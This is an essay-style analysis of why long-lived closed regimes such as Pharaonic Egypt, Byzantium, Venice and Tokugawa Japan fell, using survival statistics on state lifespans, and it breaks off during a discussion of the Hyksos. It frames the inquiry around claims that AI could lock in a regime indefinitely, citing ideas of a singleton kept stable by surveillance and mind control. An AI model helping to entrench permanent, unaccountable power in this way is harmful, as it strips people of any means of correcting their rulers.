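# Why the longest-lived closed regimes fell, and whether AI would have saved them

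## What a regime must do to last indefinitely

A closed regime is a government that reserves supreme power for one family, office or class and limits outside influence on its rulers or its subjects. Pharaonic Egypt, the Byzantine Empire, the Venetian Republic and Tokugawa Japan were closed regimes that lasted from about 250 years in Japan to about 3,000 years in Egypt before they fell. North Korea is a surviving closed regime, ruled by the Kim family since 1948.

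Historians have a separate list of causes for each of the four falls, so comparing the falls requires a general account of what a regime must do to survive. A philosopher, a novelist and a group of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have each offered something like one. Their accounts overlap, and four requirements cover most of their content. To last indefinitely, a regime must hold off outside powers, keep its elite from splitting into factions, pass on power safely, and enforce its orders throughout its territory.

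### Three accounts of how rulers keep or lose power

The most demanding standard is the singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine could all qualify.

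None of the five regimes came close to this, because each shared the world with other states. Bostrom listed several dangers that other states pose to a badly run one, only one of them military. Rivals may overtake it in competition or invade it, some of its people may emigrate, foreign technology may filter in, and the example of a more flourishing society may inspire reform or revolution. A singleton would face none of these dangers, and Bostrom thought that one might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop internal challenges from emerging.

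George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), about a one-party dictatorship called Oceania, includes a long extract from a forbidden treatise on how the ruling Party keeps power. According to the treatise, a ruling group can fall in only four ways: an outside power conquers it, it governs so inefficiently that the masses revolt, it lets a strong and discontented "Middle group" form, or it loses "its own self-confidence and willingness to govern". A ruling class that could guard against all four would stay in power permanently. The treatise dismisses the danger of conquest because none of the novel's three remaining powers can conquer another, and the danger of mass revolt because people with no standard of comparison never become aware that they are oppressed. The remaining dangers are that able, ambitious people with too little to do will split off and that doubt will grow among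 the rulers themselves. The treatise's author is fictional, and the argument comes with no evidence.

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) quoted Orwell's four ways a ruling group can fall from power, and thought a totalitarian state could have lasted much longer than the twentieth century's examples did. Stalin and Mao were secure while they starved millions, and in his account their systems softened later because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth. Caplan admitted that he had very few cases to go on, and counted the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one data point. His quotation also omits a sentence from Orwell's treatise, which says that the four causes "do not operate singly" and that as a rule all of them are present in some degree. The same caution applies to naming the one requirement that a regime failed, since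 it will often have failed more than one.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman came to the subject from AI. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) they argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would make it feasible to build institutions that last for millions of years. Lock-in, roughly, is the point after which some important feature of the future is very unlikely ever to change. An obvious objection is that no government has come anywhere near such a lifespan. They answer it with a list of what made sovereign states unstable in the past:

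- Foreign intervention. This covers invasion, as when the Spanish and their local allies ended the Aztec empire after about a century, and also subtler pressure, such as the sight of richer and happier neighbours.
- Ageing and death. A leader eventually hands over to someone who may want to run things differently.
- Technological or social change that favours new values. Agriculture probably made people more willing to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread.
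- Internal rebellion. Sometimes the regime's own essential supporters launch a coup, or let one go ahead when they could have stopped it. In other cases a rebellion is strong enough to succeed even though those supporters oppose it.

Finnveden and colleagues use this list of causes to argue that past instability is weak evidence against future stability, since AI might weaken or remove them. They do not claim that the list is complete or that its items are mutually exclusive.

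### The four requirements

In the first requirement, an outside power can be a foreign state or army, but foreign trade and ideas can also overturn a regime. A faction is an organised group inside the ruling elite that tries to take power or break away. Succession is the transfer of supreme power when a ruler dies or leaves office. Enforcement is a regime's ability to make its officials and soldiers carry out its orders and its subjects obey them. The three accounts correspond to these requirements as follows.

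| Requirement | Bostrom's two powers | Orwell's four ways to fall | Finnveden and colleagues' sources of instability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold off outside powers | Prevent external threats | Conquest from without | Foreign intervention |
| Prevent faction | Prevent internal threats | A discontented middle group | Rebellion that the regime's supporters launch |
| Pass on power safely | Prevent internal threats | (none) | Ageing and death |
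| Enforce orders | Control the major features of the domain | Mass revolt | Rebellion that supporters allow or cannot defeat |
| No clear place | (none) | Loss of the will to govern | Change that favours new values |

Orwell's list omits succession because the Party in his novel rules as a body, and its figurehead, Big Brother, is a face on posters who will in all likelihood never die. Real regimes have leaders who die, and people disagree about how much this threatens them. Caplan called succession the key to longevity. Finnveden and colleagues counter with an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, unpublished when they wrote, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

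Both claims could be true. Sandberg's figure is about how long one person holds office, and most dictators presumably lose it before old age can end their rule. Whether the regime outlives the person is a separate question. In *Why Dictatorships Fall*, the political scientists Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) found that the death of a dictator who had concentrated great power in himself was especially likely to cause a regime crisis. Caplan worried specifically about whether an heir would keep the founder's convictions. A regime can fail before that point if the chosen heir never takes power.

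Mass revolt fits only roughly under enforcement. Orwell's treatise attributes revolt to inefficient government, whereas enforcement concerns whether soldiers will obey orders to put down a revolt and are strong enough to do it. A regime can govern very badly for a long time and still have soldiers who are obedient and strong enough, which is more or less Caplan's point about Stalin and Mao.

The two causes in the bottom row of the table, a ruling group's loss of confidence and a society's change of values, are hard to place because both concern what people believe. Beliefs usually bring a regime down through one of the four requirements. In Caplan's account of the Soviet Union, for example, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, did not restrict itself to hard-line candidates. A reformer became leader in 1985, and the state collapsed six years later. On this account, the loss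 of conviction did its damage through the succession. In another regime it might split the elite or leave soldiers unwilling to fight.

The will to govern could arguably still be counted as a fifth requirement. Orwell's treatise calls the mental attitude of the ruling class the determining factor, and rulers who simply decided to stop ruling would have failed none of the other four. But a loss of will is hard to establish, because historians are often tempted to infer it from the fall it is supposed to explain, whereas a lost battle or a disputed throne leaves its own record. It is more useful as a possible reason why a regime failed one of the four than as a separate requirement.

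### What each regime closed

"Closed" means something different in each case. Tokugawa Japan closed its borders. From the 1630s, the shogunate, the military government of the Tokugawa family, forbade its subjects to travel abroad and confined foreign trade to a few channels that it controlled. Venice depended on foreign trade but closed its ruling class. From 1297, membership of the Great Council, the assembly that chose the republic's officers, became the hereditary right of a fixed group of families, with occasional exceptions.

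In Egypt and Byzantium, the ruler's office was closed because it was sacred. Egyptians regarded their king as a god on earth, and Byzantines believed that God had chosen their emperor. These beliefs did not protect individual rulers very well. A general or a foreign conqueror could replace them, but then had to rule as pharaoh or as Christian emperor. Cleopatra VII belonged to a Macedonian Greek dynasty and, according to the World History Encyclopedia's *Cleopatra VII*, presented herself as an Egyptian queen. Foreign goods and people entered both countries for much of their history, so they fit the definition's limit on outside influence more loosely than Japan does.

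North Korea keeps its borders closed and power within one family. Caplan cited it as an example of a "hermit kingdom", a state that shields its future leaders from outside ideas at the risk of falling behind its neighbours.

### Why the length depends on what one counts

Answers to how long Egypt lasted can differ by a factor of ten. Counted as a state, it lasted a little over three thousand years, from the accession of King Aha to Rome's annexation in 30 BC. According to the University of Oxford's *Pinpointing when the First Dynasty of Kings ruled Egypt*, a team led by Michael Dee combined over 100 new radiocarbon dates with archaeological evidence and dated Aha's accession to between 3111 and 3045 BC, with 68% probability.

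The figure is much smaller when counted by dynasty. Manetho, an Egyptian priest of the third century BC, divided Egypt's rulers into thirty dynasties. The longest of these in the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *List of Rulers of Ancient Egypt and Nubia*, which starts with Dynasty 3, is Dynasty 18, at about 255 years. The Ptolemies, Cleopatra's family, ruled for about 274 years.

The third option is to define a regime by the rules through which people gained and held power. The political scientist Barbara Geddes did this in 1999, defining a regime as the formal and informal rules and procedures for selecting national leaders and policies. She did not count periods of instability between regimes as regimes. By this definition, a new family on the Egyptian throne did not end the regime as long as it ruled as the old one had. In Japan, by contrast, the Tokugawa rules ended for good in 1868, while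 the state and its imperial dynasty continued.

Here, a regime falls when the rules that decide who holds power end permanently. Losing one ruler or dynasty is not enough. A breakdown is a period in which central rule fails and someone later restores it. The Metropolitan Museum of Art dates Egypt's First Intermediate Period to about 2150–2030 BC and its Second to about 1640–1540 BC. Both were breakdowns, because kings reunited the country each time. In Byzantium, the crusader conquest of Constantinople in 1204 led to a breakdown, because a Byzantine emperor recovered the city in 1261. The Ottoman conquest of 1453 was a fall. People can tell the two apart only in hindsight, so nobody living in Egypt in 2100 BC could have known whether the regime had fallen or only broken down.

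Counting regimes by their ruling group instead of their rules would give different results. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) distinguishes three outcomes when an autocrat loses power: democratically elected leaders replace the ruling group, someone from inside the group takes over and the regime persists, or a different group takes control and sets up a new autocracy. In its data on 280 autocratic regimes, changes from one autocracy to another make up about half of all regime changes. By this standard, many Byzantine usurpers with followers of their own would have founded new regimes, even if they kept every title and ceremony, and Byzantium would become a string of short regimes. Counting by rules produces fewer, longer regimes, so it makes Egypt and Byzantium look longer-lived in any comparison of lifespans.

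### The five cases

| Regime | Start | End | Form of rule | Event that ended it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pharaonic Egypt | About 3100 BC, accession of King Aha | 30 BC | King in a sacred office, under many successive dynasties | Rome annexed Egypt on the death of Cleopatra VII |
| Byzantine Empire | AD 330, when Constantine inaugurated Constantinople | 1453 | Emperor in a sacred office, with no fixed law of succession | The Ottoman army took Constantinople |
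| Venetian Republic | 697 by tradition; ruling class closed from 1297 | 1797 | Elected head of state (the doge) and councils of hereditary nobles | The Great Council voted to dissolve itself under threat from Napoleon's army |
| Tokugawa Japan | 1603 | 1868 | Hereditary military ruler (the shogun), whom the emperor formally appointed | Opponents from several domains took power in the emperor's name |
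| North Korea | 1948 | Still in place | One-party state under three generations of the Kim family | None |

Several of these dates depend on what one counts as the start or end of a regime. Manetho's thirty dynasties end in 343 BC, when Persia reconquered Egypt. If a foreign royal house breaks the rules of succession, the Egyptian regime ended then, three centuries before Cleopatra. Some historians begin Byzantium in 395, with the final division of the Roman Empire, though the Byzantines always called their state Roman. Venice lasted about 1,100 years counting from the traditional first doge, and exactly 500 counting from the closing of the Great Council, which is the relevant start for a closed regime.

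The early Egyptian dates are also uncertain. The Carlos Museum's *Egyptian Chronology* starts the Early Dynastic period about 2950 BC, roughly a century after the Oxford team's date for Aha. Rival chronologies for later periods have differed by up to a hundred years. *Resolution of the High versus Low debate for Old and Middle Kingdom Egypt* (2025) adds 48 high-precision radiocarbon dates and rejects the later of the two chronologies for both kingdoms. The Metropolitan Museum of Art's list is from 2002, so its dates for the First Intermediate Period may be off by some decades.

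## How long states have lasted

To learn how often regimes fail the four requirements, researchers have collected the start and end dates of dozens or hundreds of past states and looked for a pattern in their lifespans. They focus on the hazard rate, the chance that a regime which has survived so far will end in the next year. If this rate keeps rising with age, as it does in people, no regime can put off its end for long. If it stays level, an old regime is no more likely to end in the next year than a new one, and a regime that could push the rate low enough might last almost indefinitely.

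### Do states age?

Using dates compiled by the political scientist Rein Taagepera, Arbesman (2011) found in *The Life-Spans of Empires* that the lifetimes of 41 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600 fitted an exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years. Under that distribution, an empire has roughly a 0.45% chance of ending in any given year, whatever its age, and half of empires are gone within about 150 years. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow* that the reigns of Chinese emperors also fitted an exponential distribution.

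The sample of 41 empires is small and ends at AD 600. Ciliberti's *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (2025) repeated the analysis with 168 empires from the last five thousand years and again found an exponential fit, with a longer mean lifespan of 298 years. The median was 210 years, close to the 207 expected of an exponential distribution with that mean. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and theoretical distributions, gave a p-value of 0.71, so the data offer no reason to reject the exponential. Ciliberti acknowledged that this does not prove that lifespans are exponential. The test is also somewhat lenient, because the mean of the theoretical curve came from the same data.

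Centuries of survival do not make an empire any safer. Ciliberti argues that this is because empires compete with neighbours who also adapt, so an old empire's strengths give it no lasting lead.

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) reached a different result with 324 premodern states. It used survival analysis, which calculates, for each age, what share of the states that reached it ended soon afterwards. The risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. Luke Kemp, one of the co-authors, wrote in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the team found the same trend in 291 polities from Seshat, a large historical databank. The trend remained when they left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more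 vulnerable to collapse*, the levelling-off allows a few states to last far longer than usual, whereas a person's risk of death doubles every six or seven years, so few people live past 100.

Kemp's team drew on Seshat when they compiled their list of states, so the two samples overlap, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Missing records could also produce part of the pattern. A state that lasted ten years is much less likely to have left a record of its name and its start and end dates than one that lasted two hundred. If short-lived states are missing from the databases, new states will look safer than they were, and the risk will seem to rise with age.

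Harper's *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences* found a stronger ageing effect among civilisations between 3000 BC and AD 1000. These civilisations showed what biologists call Type I survivorship, in which most members of a group live a long time and then die at similar ages, as people in rich countries do. The studies therefore disagree mainly about young states. Arbesman, Ciliberti and Scheffer's team all find a roughly constant risk for states past their second century, and all four of the regimes that fell lasted at least that long.

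### A model of growing burden

Scheffer and colleagues suggested several reasons why states might weaken with age: environmental damage, growing inequality, extractive institutions and increasing complexity. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, built a mathematical model around complexity. They started from the archaeologist Joseph Tainter's theory that a growing society spends more and more on running itself and gets less and less in return. Their equation describes an empire's territory:

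x′ = r·x·(1 − e^(αt))

- x is the empire's territory, as a fraction of its largest extent.
- x′ is the rate at which that territory is changing.
- r is the rate at which the empire expands early on, before the burden matters.
- t is time, counted from the year of largest extent, so it is negative before the peak.
- α (alpha) is the rate at which the burden of administration and coordination grows.

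Long before the peak, the burden e^(αt) is close to zero and the territory grows at about the rate r. At the peak the burden equals one and growth stops. After that it exceeds one, and the empire shrinks at a rate that rises each year. For the British Empire, Roman and colleagues estimated an r of 1.3% a year, an α of 7% and a peak in 1923. With those values the burden doubles about every ten years, and the empire would be losing about 1.3% of its territory a year in 1933 and nearly 10% a year in 1953.

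Roman and colleagues fitted the equation to fourteen empires, among them the Mongol, Spanish and Napoleonic, with a typical error of 3–11% of peak territory. For three of the fourteen they also looked for direct signs of the burden. In Britain's case they used the Colonial Service, which grew from about 1,000 overseas officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954, or by roughly 5–7% a year. That is close to the fitted α, but it doesn't show that the extra staff caused the empire to shrink. The German case is less convincing. They used the square root of Nazi Germany's economic output, on the theory that output grows with the square of the interactions in an economy. The growth rate matches the model's figure only because taking the square root halves it, to about 3%.

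The equation assumes the decline it is supposed to explain. With any positive r and α, the territory rises to a single peak and then shrinks towards nothing. Roman and colleagues then fitted it only to empires that did rise and shrink, after smoothing out some of the most sudden losses. Portugal lost 90% of its area between 1820 and 1822, and the Mongol Empire fell from 24 million to 11 million square kilometres in a year. Roman and colleagues attribute such jumps to how historians record dates, which may be partly right, but an invasion or a revolt could also cause a sudden collapse.

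The fitted values of α are also hard to explain by a single mechanism. With the value for the Islamic Caliphate, the burden would take about 1,300 years to double, while with the value for Imperial Japan between 1895 and 1945, it would grow nearly 3,000-fold every year.

None of the five regimes in this comparison is among the fourteen. Roman and colleagues explicitly excluded Byzantium because it repeatedly reorganised its institutions, faced persistent pressure from powers of similar strength, and went through several cycles of contraction and recovery. They required a single set of rules throughout, which is reasonable for fitting one curve but removes the empires that might show whether reform can stop the burden from growing. Tim Lenton, a co-author of the study of 324 states, told Washington State University that some past societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but "had to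 reinvent themselves in the process".

Ciliberti's results are also evidence against the idea that every empire rises and then declines. In the study, empires that lasted less than three centuries grew to their largest size and stayed there until they ended. Only longer-lived empires shrank noticeably, over about the last fifth of their existence. Ciliberti measured size crudely, by counting the modern countries an empire covered, but the results suggest that many empires ended without shrinking first.

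### What counts as a state

All these results depend on what the compilers counted as a state and as its end. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes the database behind the study of 324 states. Kemp defined a state as a set of centralised institutions that extract resources by coercion and impose rules on the population of a territory. An end date marks a significant change in a state's form, function or sovereignty. The endings therefore include complete collapses, Rome's change from republic to empire, and coups that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. Many of these are not falls as defined here, because the rules for choosing a ruler outlived the ruling family, so a regime is probably less likely to fall in a given year than a state in the database is to end.

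Such choices especially affect the figures for long-lived regimes. Kemp's list divides Egypt into several states, the first covering Dynasties I and II. It leaves out city-states and 30 polities, including the Venetian Empire, whose dates or status as states were too uncertain. In Ciliberti's data, Venice is one of the five longest-lived empires, at just over a thousand years. Rome and Byzantium form one continuous state in the same data, but each Chinese dynasty has its own entry.

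Byzantium's lifespan varies almost fourfold depending on the end date chosen. Kemp's BBC article mentions three possible end dates, which give these lifespans counting from 330: the loss of much of its territory to the Islamic caliphates in the seventh century (about 300 years), the crusader conquest in 1204 (874 years) and the Ottoman conquest in 1453 (1,123 years). Kemp's team used both the highest and the lowest credible dates for each state. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge also describes a stricter version of the dataset, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. Byzantium would probably end in 1204 by that rule, since 57 years passed before a Byzantine emperor recovered Constantinople.

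The news site NZCity reports that Kemp and his colleagues put the average life of a state at 326 years. It gives an average of 155 years for "mega-empires" of more than a million square kilometres. *Contact Inequality* (2020), a paper about how old an alien civilisation would probably be if humans ever detected one, fits an exponential distribution with a mean of 336 years to the lifespans of past human civilisations, but notes that its sample is neither representative nor unbiased. A twofold difference between averages makes little difference to whether a regime could last a million years, but it matters more when judging whether a particular regime's lifespan was unusual.

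### The odds of a thousand years, and of a million

With a mean life of 220 years, an empire's chance of lasting 1,000 years is e^(−1000/220), or about 1%. With Ciliberti's mean of 298 years, it is 3.5%, so about six of the 168 empires should have lasted that long, and at least five did. The same calculation gives the four fallen regimes the following chances of lasting as long as they did.

| Regime | Lifespan in years | Chance if the mean is 220 years | Chance if the mean is 298 years |
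| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokugawa Japan | 265 | 30% | 41% |
| Venice, from 1297 | 500 | 10% | 19% |
| Byzantium, 330 to 1453 | 1,123 | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| Egypt, counted as one regime | About 3,070 | About 1 in a million | About 1 in 30,000 |

Tokugawa Japan's lifespan needs no special explanation, since nearly a third of empires would last that long if all of them faced the average risk of falling. Venice lasted longer than most, but not remarkably long. Egypt's lifespan is very hard to attribute to luck. Either its risk of falling was far below average, or it was really a series of states, as Kemp lists it.

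Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued that AI could make institutions last for millions of years. For an even chance of surviving one million years, a regime needs a constant risk of collapse of about 0.00007% a year (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by a million). The risk for Arbesman's empires was about 6,600 times as high. The regime would have to keep its risk that low the whole time, because a single century at the empires' rate would bring a 37% chance of collapse.

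The calculation assumes that a state's risk of ending is the same at every age. If the risk rises for the first two centuries, as Scheffer and colleagues found, very long survival is even rarer for the same average lifespan.

Some people instead treat long survival as a sign of more to come. *Theories and Models*, a chapter on predicting societal collapse, describes a version of this argument by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. If we observe something at a random moment in its life, there is a 95% chance that the moment falls outside the first and last 2.5% of that life. Its remaining life should then be between one thirty-ninth of its present age and 39 times that age. For humanity, Gott's range was 5,100 years to 7.8 million years. For North Korea, which is 78 years old in 2026, it would be two years to about 3,000 years, a range too wide to be much use. The argument suits cases where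 we know only the age. For empires we also know how long many others lasted, and if Arbesman is right, an empire's age doesn't help predict how long it has left.

### What happens when some risks disappear

A regime ends as soon as it fails any one of the four requirements. Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks. If the risks are independent, the total hazard rate is the sum of four smaller rates, one each for outside powers, faction, succession and enforcement. No one has measured the four rates, but as an illustration, suppose that each is a quarter of the 0.45% a year that Arbesman's data imply.

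| Risks removed | Hazard rate per year | Mean life in years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.45% | 220 | 1% |
| One | 0.34% | 293 | 3% |
| Two | 0.23% | 440 | 10% |
| Three | 0.11% | 880 | 32% |

A regime that solved three of its four problems completely would last four times as long on average, but would still have practically no chance of lasting a million years. To have an even chance, it would also have to cut the remaining risk by a factor of about 1,640.

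*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer simulation of farming states in the Old World. In the simulation, 30% of states ended through internal crises, which break out when a growing population has filled the available elite positions, and other states annexed the remaining 70%. If real states ended in those proportions, and the risks were independent, eliminating internal crises would raise a mean lifespan of 220 years to 314, while eliminating annexation would raise it to 733.

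The figure of 733 is probably too high, because the risks are not independent even in the simulation. Large states faced fewer rivals that could invade them, but they were more likely to suffer an internal crisis, which ended all of the largest empires. They did not last correspondingly longer. A regime that escapes conquest may later fail in another way, and its greater size can make that failure more likely.

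The dependence between risks can also work in a regime's favour. The archaeologist Tim Kohler, another of Scheffer's co-authors, said in the Washington State University release that droughts and catastrophes are often just triggers, and that whether they bring a society down depends on its internal dynamics. If the same is true of invasions, a regime that prevented faction would also remove some of the danger from abroad, and would gain more than the table suggests. But a remedy for one risk can make another worse. A ruler who fears a coup may weaken his generals and so make the country easier to invade.

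It is hard to tell from historical records which effect is stronger, because each state ends only once and nobody can observe when it would have fallen to the other causes. Some set of independent risks could have produced any record that gives only the dates and causes of past endings.

### The problem with studying survivors

Long-lived closed regimes are a skewed sample, because their survival is the reason for choosing them. If every empire in Ciliberti's data had faced the same risk of collapse, whatever its institutions, about six would still have lasted a thousand years. A historian who studied those six would probably find something they shared, such as a sacred ruler or a well-defended capital. To show that a sacred ruler helped, the historian would also need to know how many short-lived regimes had one. China's Qin dynasty, whose founder took a title with divine associations, lasted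 only 15 years.

States probably differed in how robust they were. Fragile states end early, so the survivors in an older group are more robust on average. The average risk of ending then falls with age even if no single state becomes safer. If individual states also weaken with time, the two effects could roughly cancel out. A level hazard rate like Arbesman's is therefore compatible with each state growing more fragile, and the levelling-off after two centuries in Scheffer and colleagues' data might have the same explanation.

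Comparing a regime with itself at different times avoids some of these problems. Byzantium lost its capital in 1204 and recovered it, then lost it for good in 1453, though its rules for choosing an emperor had changed little. New lines of kings reunited Egypt each of the three times it broke apart, but no native king restored the old order after the Persian reconquest of 343 BC. A difference between the crises a regime survived and the one that ended it is better evidence of why it fell than a feature that several long-lived regimes share.

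## Enforcing rule over the provinces: Egypt's Intermediate Periods

Central rule in Egypt broke down three times before foreign powers ended it for good. Egyptologists call these breakdowns the First, Second and Third Intermediate Periods, and the long stretches of united rule before them the Old, Middle and New Kingdoms. On a widely used chronology, which differs by a few decades from the Metropolitan Museum of Art's, the breakdowns lasted about 126, 100 and 405 years. Together they make up a fifth of the time between King Aha and Cleopatra.

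In all three Intermediate Periods, Egypt kept its provinces, temples and farmers but had more than one ruler at a time. The causes varied, and much of the evidence for them comes from inscriptions that officials and kings commissioned to praise themselves.

### How the pharaohs governed

Egyptians held their king responsible for keeping the world in order, including the Nile flood. A chief minister, the vizier, ran the administration for him. The kings divided the country into provinces, eventually 42 of them. Historians often call a province a nome and its governor a nomarch, though some now avoid "nomarch" because it is Greek and does not match any single Egyptian title.

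Nearly all the state's wealth depended on the flood. Each summer, monsoon rain in the Ethiopian highlands made the Nile rise, and from about July to October it covered the fields on either side. Farmers ploughed and sowed when the water went down and harvested early the next year. A low flood left fields dry, and a very high one broke the dikes and canals, so either could cause a famine. In a normal year, the harvest was easy to tax. Grain keeps well and is simple to measure, the fields lay in a narrow strip along the river, and farmers had few places to flee because most of the surrounding land was desert.

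*Taxation* (Katary 2011) reconstructs how Egypt's kings collected taxes. In the earliest dynasties the king toured the Nile every two years while his officials recorded herds, fields, precious metals and people. They also recorded the height of the flood and used it to calculate the tax on fields. Egypt had no coins until the first millennium BC, so people paid in grain, cattle and other goods. They also owed compulsory labour, called the corvée. The royal treasury stored the goods and used them to supply the court, building projects, border posts and trading expeditions.

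Katary cites the view that the central government's reach into the countryside is unknown and probably unknowable. Surviving records do show that the state could punish disobedience harshly. A scene in the tomb of Khentika, a Sixth Dynasty vizier, shows five estate governors being beaten for corruption or for failing to hand over revenue. According to a Middle Kingdom papyrus, the state sentenced eighty people who had fled compulsory labour to work on government land indefinitely, and imprisoned their families until they came back. Neither record shows how many others went unpunished.

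Temples owned land, collected taxes from it and received a share of the state's revenue. From the Fourth Dynasty onwards, kings exempted some temples from tax and labour, but Katary doubts that this did the crown much harm in the Old Kingdom. The exemptions mainly protected temples from unauthorised officials, none of them covered the levy on cattle, and a letter supposedly from King Pepy II demands supplies from every temple without exception.

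By the New Kingdom the temples were much richer. The Wilbour Papyrus, a survey from about 1140 BC, covers some 2,800 plots in Middle Egypt. Large tracts that field labourers worked for an institution owed 30% of the harvest, while smallholders paid a low fixed rate on a tiny part of their land. Staff from the temple of Amun at Thebes, in the south, collected the grain and took it to the temple's own granary. Historians still argue about whether to call these payments taxes or rents, but for enforcement it matters more that one temple handled so much of the grain.

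### The First Intermediate Period: governors and floods

In the Old Kingdom, the royal family had complete authority until the end of the Fourth Dynasty, whose kings built the pyramids at Giza, according to the encyclopedia entry *Radjedef to the Eighth Dynasty*. Katary found that from the late Fifth Dynasty, the kings had trouble collecting taxes. They appointed a vizier for Upper Egypt, the long southern stretch of the valley, and based him at Abydos, several hundred kilometres from the capital at Memphis. Pepy II later put the southern nobles' tax collecting under this vizier's direct control.

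Meanwhile, the governors had begun to pass their posts on to their sons. Governors depended on the king for their careers when he appointed them and could move them to other provinces, but a governor who inherited his post depended on his family's standing in the province, where he also built his tomb. He still collected the king's grain, but he had more say over how much of it went downriver, and the king had no easy way to replace him. By the last years of the Sixth Dynasty, according to *End of a dynasty* (2012), provincial governors treated their regions as their own property.

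The succession then failed as well. *End of a dynasty* gives Pepy II a reign of more than 90 years, though many Egyptologists put it at about 60. After him, at least 18 kings held the throne within about 20 years. Manetho gave the Seventh Dynasty seventy kings in seventy days, probably to convey that nobody was in charge.

A new line of kings took over at Herakleopolis, a city south of Memphis. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, they directly controlled the country only as far as the fifth province of Upper Egypt. The governors of the four provinces beyond it professed loyalty to Herakleopolis but fought one another. Ankhtifi, who governed the third province, absorbed the two southernmost. Loyalty could still be real where governors had personal ties to the kings. Khety I, governor of Asyut, had grown up with the king's sons, and his family stood by Herakleopolis.

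Ankhtifi's tomb at el-Mo'alla contains one of the best-known Egyptian accounts of famine. He claims that all of Upper Egypt was dying of hunger and that people were eating their children, but that he let nobody starve in his own province. Historians used to read such texts fairly literally. National Geographic (2015) traces much of the twentieth-century picture of the period to another such text, the *Admonitions of Ipuwer*, a lament over a country in chaos. The only surviving copy dates from the thirteenth century BC, about nine hundred years after the Old Kingdom ended.

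Climate research later seemed to support the texts. A long dry spell set in across much of the Middle East and north-east Africa around 2200 BC. Sediments and archaeological remains in Egypt suggest that the level of the Nile dropped, the lakes it fed shrank and desert sand spread into the valley. Low floods would have reduced the harvest and therefore tax revenue, and a king who could not pay his officials would have had little control over them. He would also have lost prestige, since people held him responsible for the flood.

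The Egyptologist Juan Carlos Moreno García objects that boasting about famine relief was a literary commonplace. As Demidchik summarises his view, governors used such boasts to claim legitimacy once there was no longer a single monarchy at Memphis to confer it. This would explain the timing of the boasts without a general famine, though some inscriptions, such as a group from Dendera, fit the theory badly. Thomas Schneider, another Egyptologist, told National Geographic that most of his colleagues no longer think the Old Kingdom ended suddenly. He also said that climate stress affected regions differently and did not always make things worse.

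*Climate Change, State-Building and Societal Resilience in Ancient Egypt* (Gholami Oskuyi and Guerriero, 2024) compiles what it calls the first province-by-province data on climate, institutions and population in Bronze Age Egypt, and reports patterns inconsistent with drought causing the breakdown. *End of the Old Kingdom* (Müller-Wollermann, 2014), as quoted by the website Facts and Details, treats climate as one of several contested explanations. The older one is growing decentralisation, and the newest, from the Egyptologist Karl Jansen-Winkeln, is an attack by foreigners from the north-east.

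The dates are too uncertain to show whether drought came before the collapse or after it, because chronologies of the Old Kingdom differ by decades and only a few decades separate Pepy II's death from the rise of Herakleopolis. Low floods probably made things worse in some places. But the kings had been trying to regain control of southern taxes for well over a century by the time the throne began to change hands every year, so the First Intermediate Period looks like a failure of enforcement first and of succession second. Katary lists provincial independence, overspending, poor floods and rising inequality together as causes. Ankhtifi's text is good evidence of provincial independence, even if the famine is an exaggeration. He commands troops, feeds the population and takes the credit himself, and his tomb mentions a king only once, in a short line about the flood.

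One could also count the governors as a faction, since they were members of the elite who broke away. But nothing suggests that they acted together, and most still acknowledged a king.

The family that reunited the country came from Thebes, in the province next to Ankhtifi's. Its rulers took over their neighbours, claimed the title of king and fought Herakleopolis for several generations until Mentuhotep II won, around 2055 BC. He took a new royal name meaning "the one who unites the Two Lands". *Egypt in darkness and chaos*, an account on the teaching site History Skills, credits him with rebuilding the central administration and taking back much of the governors' autonomy. Central control returned slowly, and some provincial families kept their posts well into the Middle Kingdom.

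### The Second Intermediate Period: the Hyksos

The Middle Kingdom held together for about four centuries. Towards the end, its Thirteenth Dynasty went through kings quickly, and the Egyptologist Kim Ryholt places at least 17 of them between 1663 and 1649 BC. By then the eastern Nile Delta had its own rulers. From about 1650 BC the Hyksos (from an Egyptian phrase for "rulers of foreign lands"), a dynasty of Near Eastern descent, ruled the north from the city of Avaris, while an Egyptian family held Thebes and Nubians ruled the far south.

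Manetho, who lived about twelve centuries after the Hyksos, described them as invaders who swept in from the north-east. For a long time his was almost the only account. Stantis, Kharobi and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Who were the Hyksos?* using the teeth of 75 people buried at Avaris. Their method relies on strontium, which passes from rock through soil and food into the body. The ratio of strontium-87 to strontium-86 varies with the local geology. Tooth enamel forms in childhood and changes little afterwards, so an adult's enamel preserves the ratio of the place where that person grew up.

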